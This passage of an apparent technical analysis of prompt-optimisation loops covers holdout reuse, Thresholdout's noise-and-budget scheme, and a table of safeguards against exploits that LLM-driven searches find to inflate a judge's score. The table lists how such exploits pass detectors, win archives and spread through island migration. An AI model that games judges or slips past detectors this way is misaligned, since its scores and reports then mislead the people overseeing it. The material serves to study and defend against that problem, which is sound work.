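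Under Wahi's rules, suites with fewer than 20 cases get no holdout. This leaves all seven compliance suites without one, and the optimiser found the preamble of legal terms in that group.

Using a holdout repeatedly makes it less reliable, even if the optimiser receives only the overall score. Suppose a program submits 100 random sets of answers to a holdout of 100 yes-or-no questions. It reverses every set that scores below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. On average, the combined answers will score about 79% on the holdout but only 50% on new questions. The holdout leaks information more slowly if a prompt search uses it only to choose a prompt or decide when to stop. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of cases that has not influenced any decision.

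*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a holdout more safely. It compares each result on the training cases with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports the training result, which reveals little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it reports the holdout result with added noise and uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops reporting results.

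The algorithm's guarantee relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can influence the answers. The privacy parameter is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the amount of noise and n is the number of held-out cases. A smaller value means less influence. Doubling n therefore allows twice the budget with the same protection.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's size. The method is also impractical for very small suites. With 19 cases, each case changes the pass rate by about 5 points, so noise large enough to hide one case would also hide most real improvements. An independent check also has to score the reserved cases, because the judge used in the search would repeat its mistakes.

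### The limits compared

| Limit | Condition for it to work | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker selection | The exploit's growth factor falls below 1 | Simple model | Improvements may die out first |
| Fewer rounds | The run ends before the exploit appears | Simple model | One carrier can become the final choice |
| Stopping rule | An independent check measures quality precisely enough | Invented tax log | A rule based on the judge's score lets the run continue |
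| Edit limit | Small edits have small effects | In one of Wahi's suites, an edit that passed the checks cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3% | Short edits can change behaviour greatly, and small edits add up |
| Niches and archives | The exploit works only in some niches | Ineffective prompts filled the archive in *AI Finds A Way* | A widely useful exploit wins every niche, and the archive then protects it |
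| Islands | Islands stay isolated and an independent check compares their winners | Exploits had the top score in two of Poudel and colleagues' four runs | Migration copies the top-scoring exploit |
| Rewriting as a filter | The exploit's inheritance rate is below 1/k and the improvement's is above it | Indirect: larger changes went with worse results in Zhang and colleagues' study | Meaningful exploits survive, while exact or combined instructions may not |
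| Mechanical checks and separate roles | The checks cover the exploit | 13 rejections or reversals in about fifty rounds at Wahi's company, few of them involving exploits | An unlisted exploit that raises the training score can pass |
| Barring flagged candidates | The detector catches enough carriers | Ishibashi and colleagues' detector flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, with no gain in the best valid score | The detector misses the same trick repeatedly |
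| Score ceiling | Exploits score above any honest solution | *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* used a ceiling after its search | Exploits with plausible scores pass |
| Critique before a run | The weakness resembles a known one | Exploits remained common in Bäuerle and colleagues' study | The search finds a new weakness |
| Frozen holdout | An independent check scores the cases and the loop seldom uses them | Gains of 11.1 points in training and 10.5 held out on Wahi's largest suite, scored by the same judge | Repeated choices overfit to the cases |
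| Reusable holdout | The holdout is large and the budget lasts | Mathematical guarantee for Thresholdout | Noise hides real gains in small suites, and the judge's own mistakes remain |
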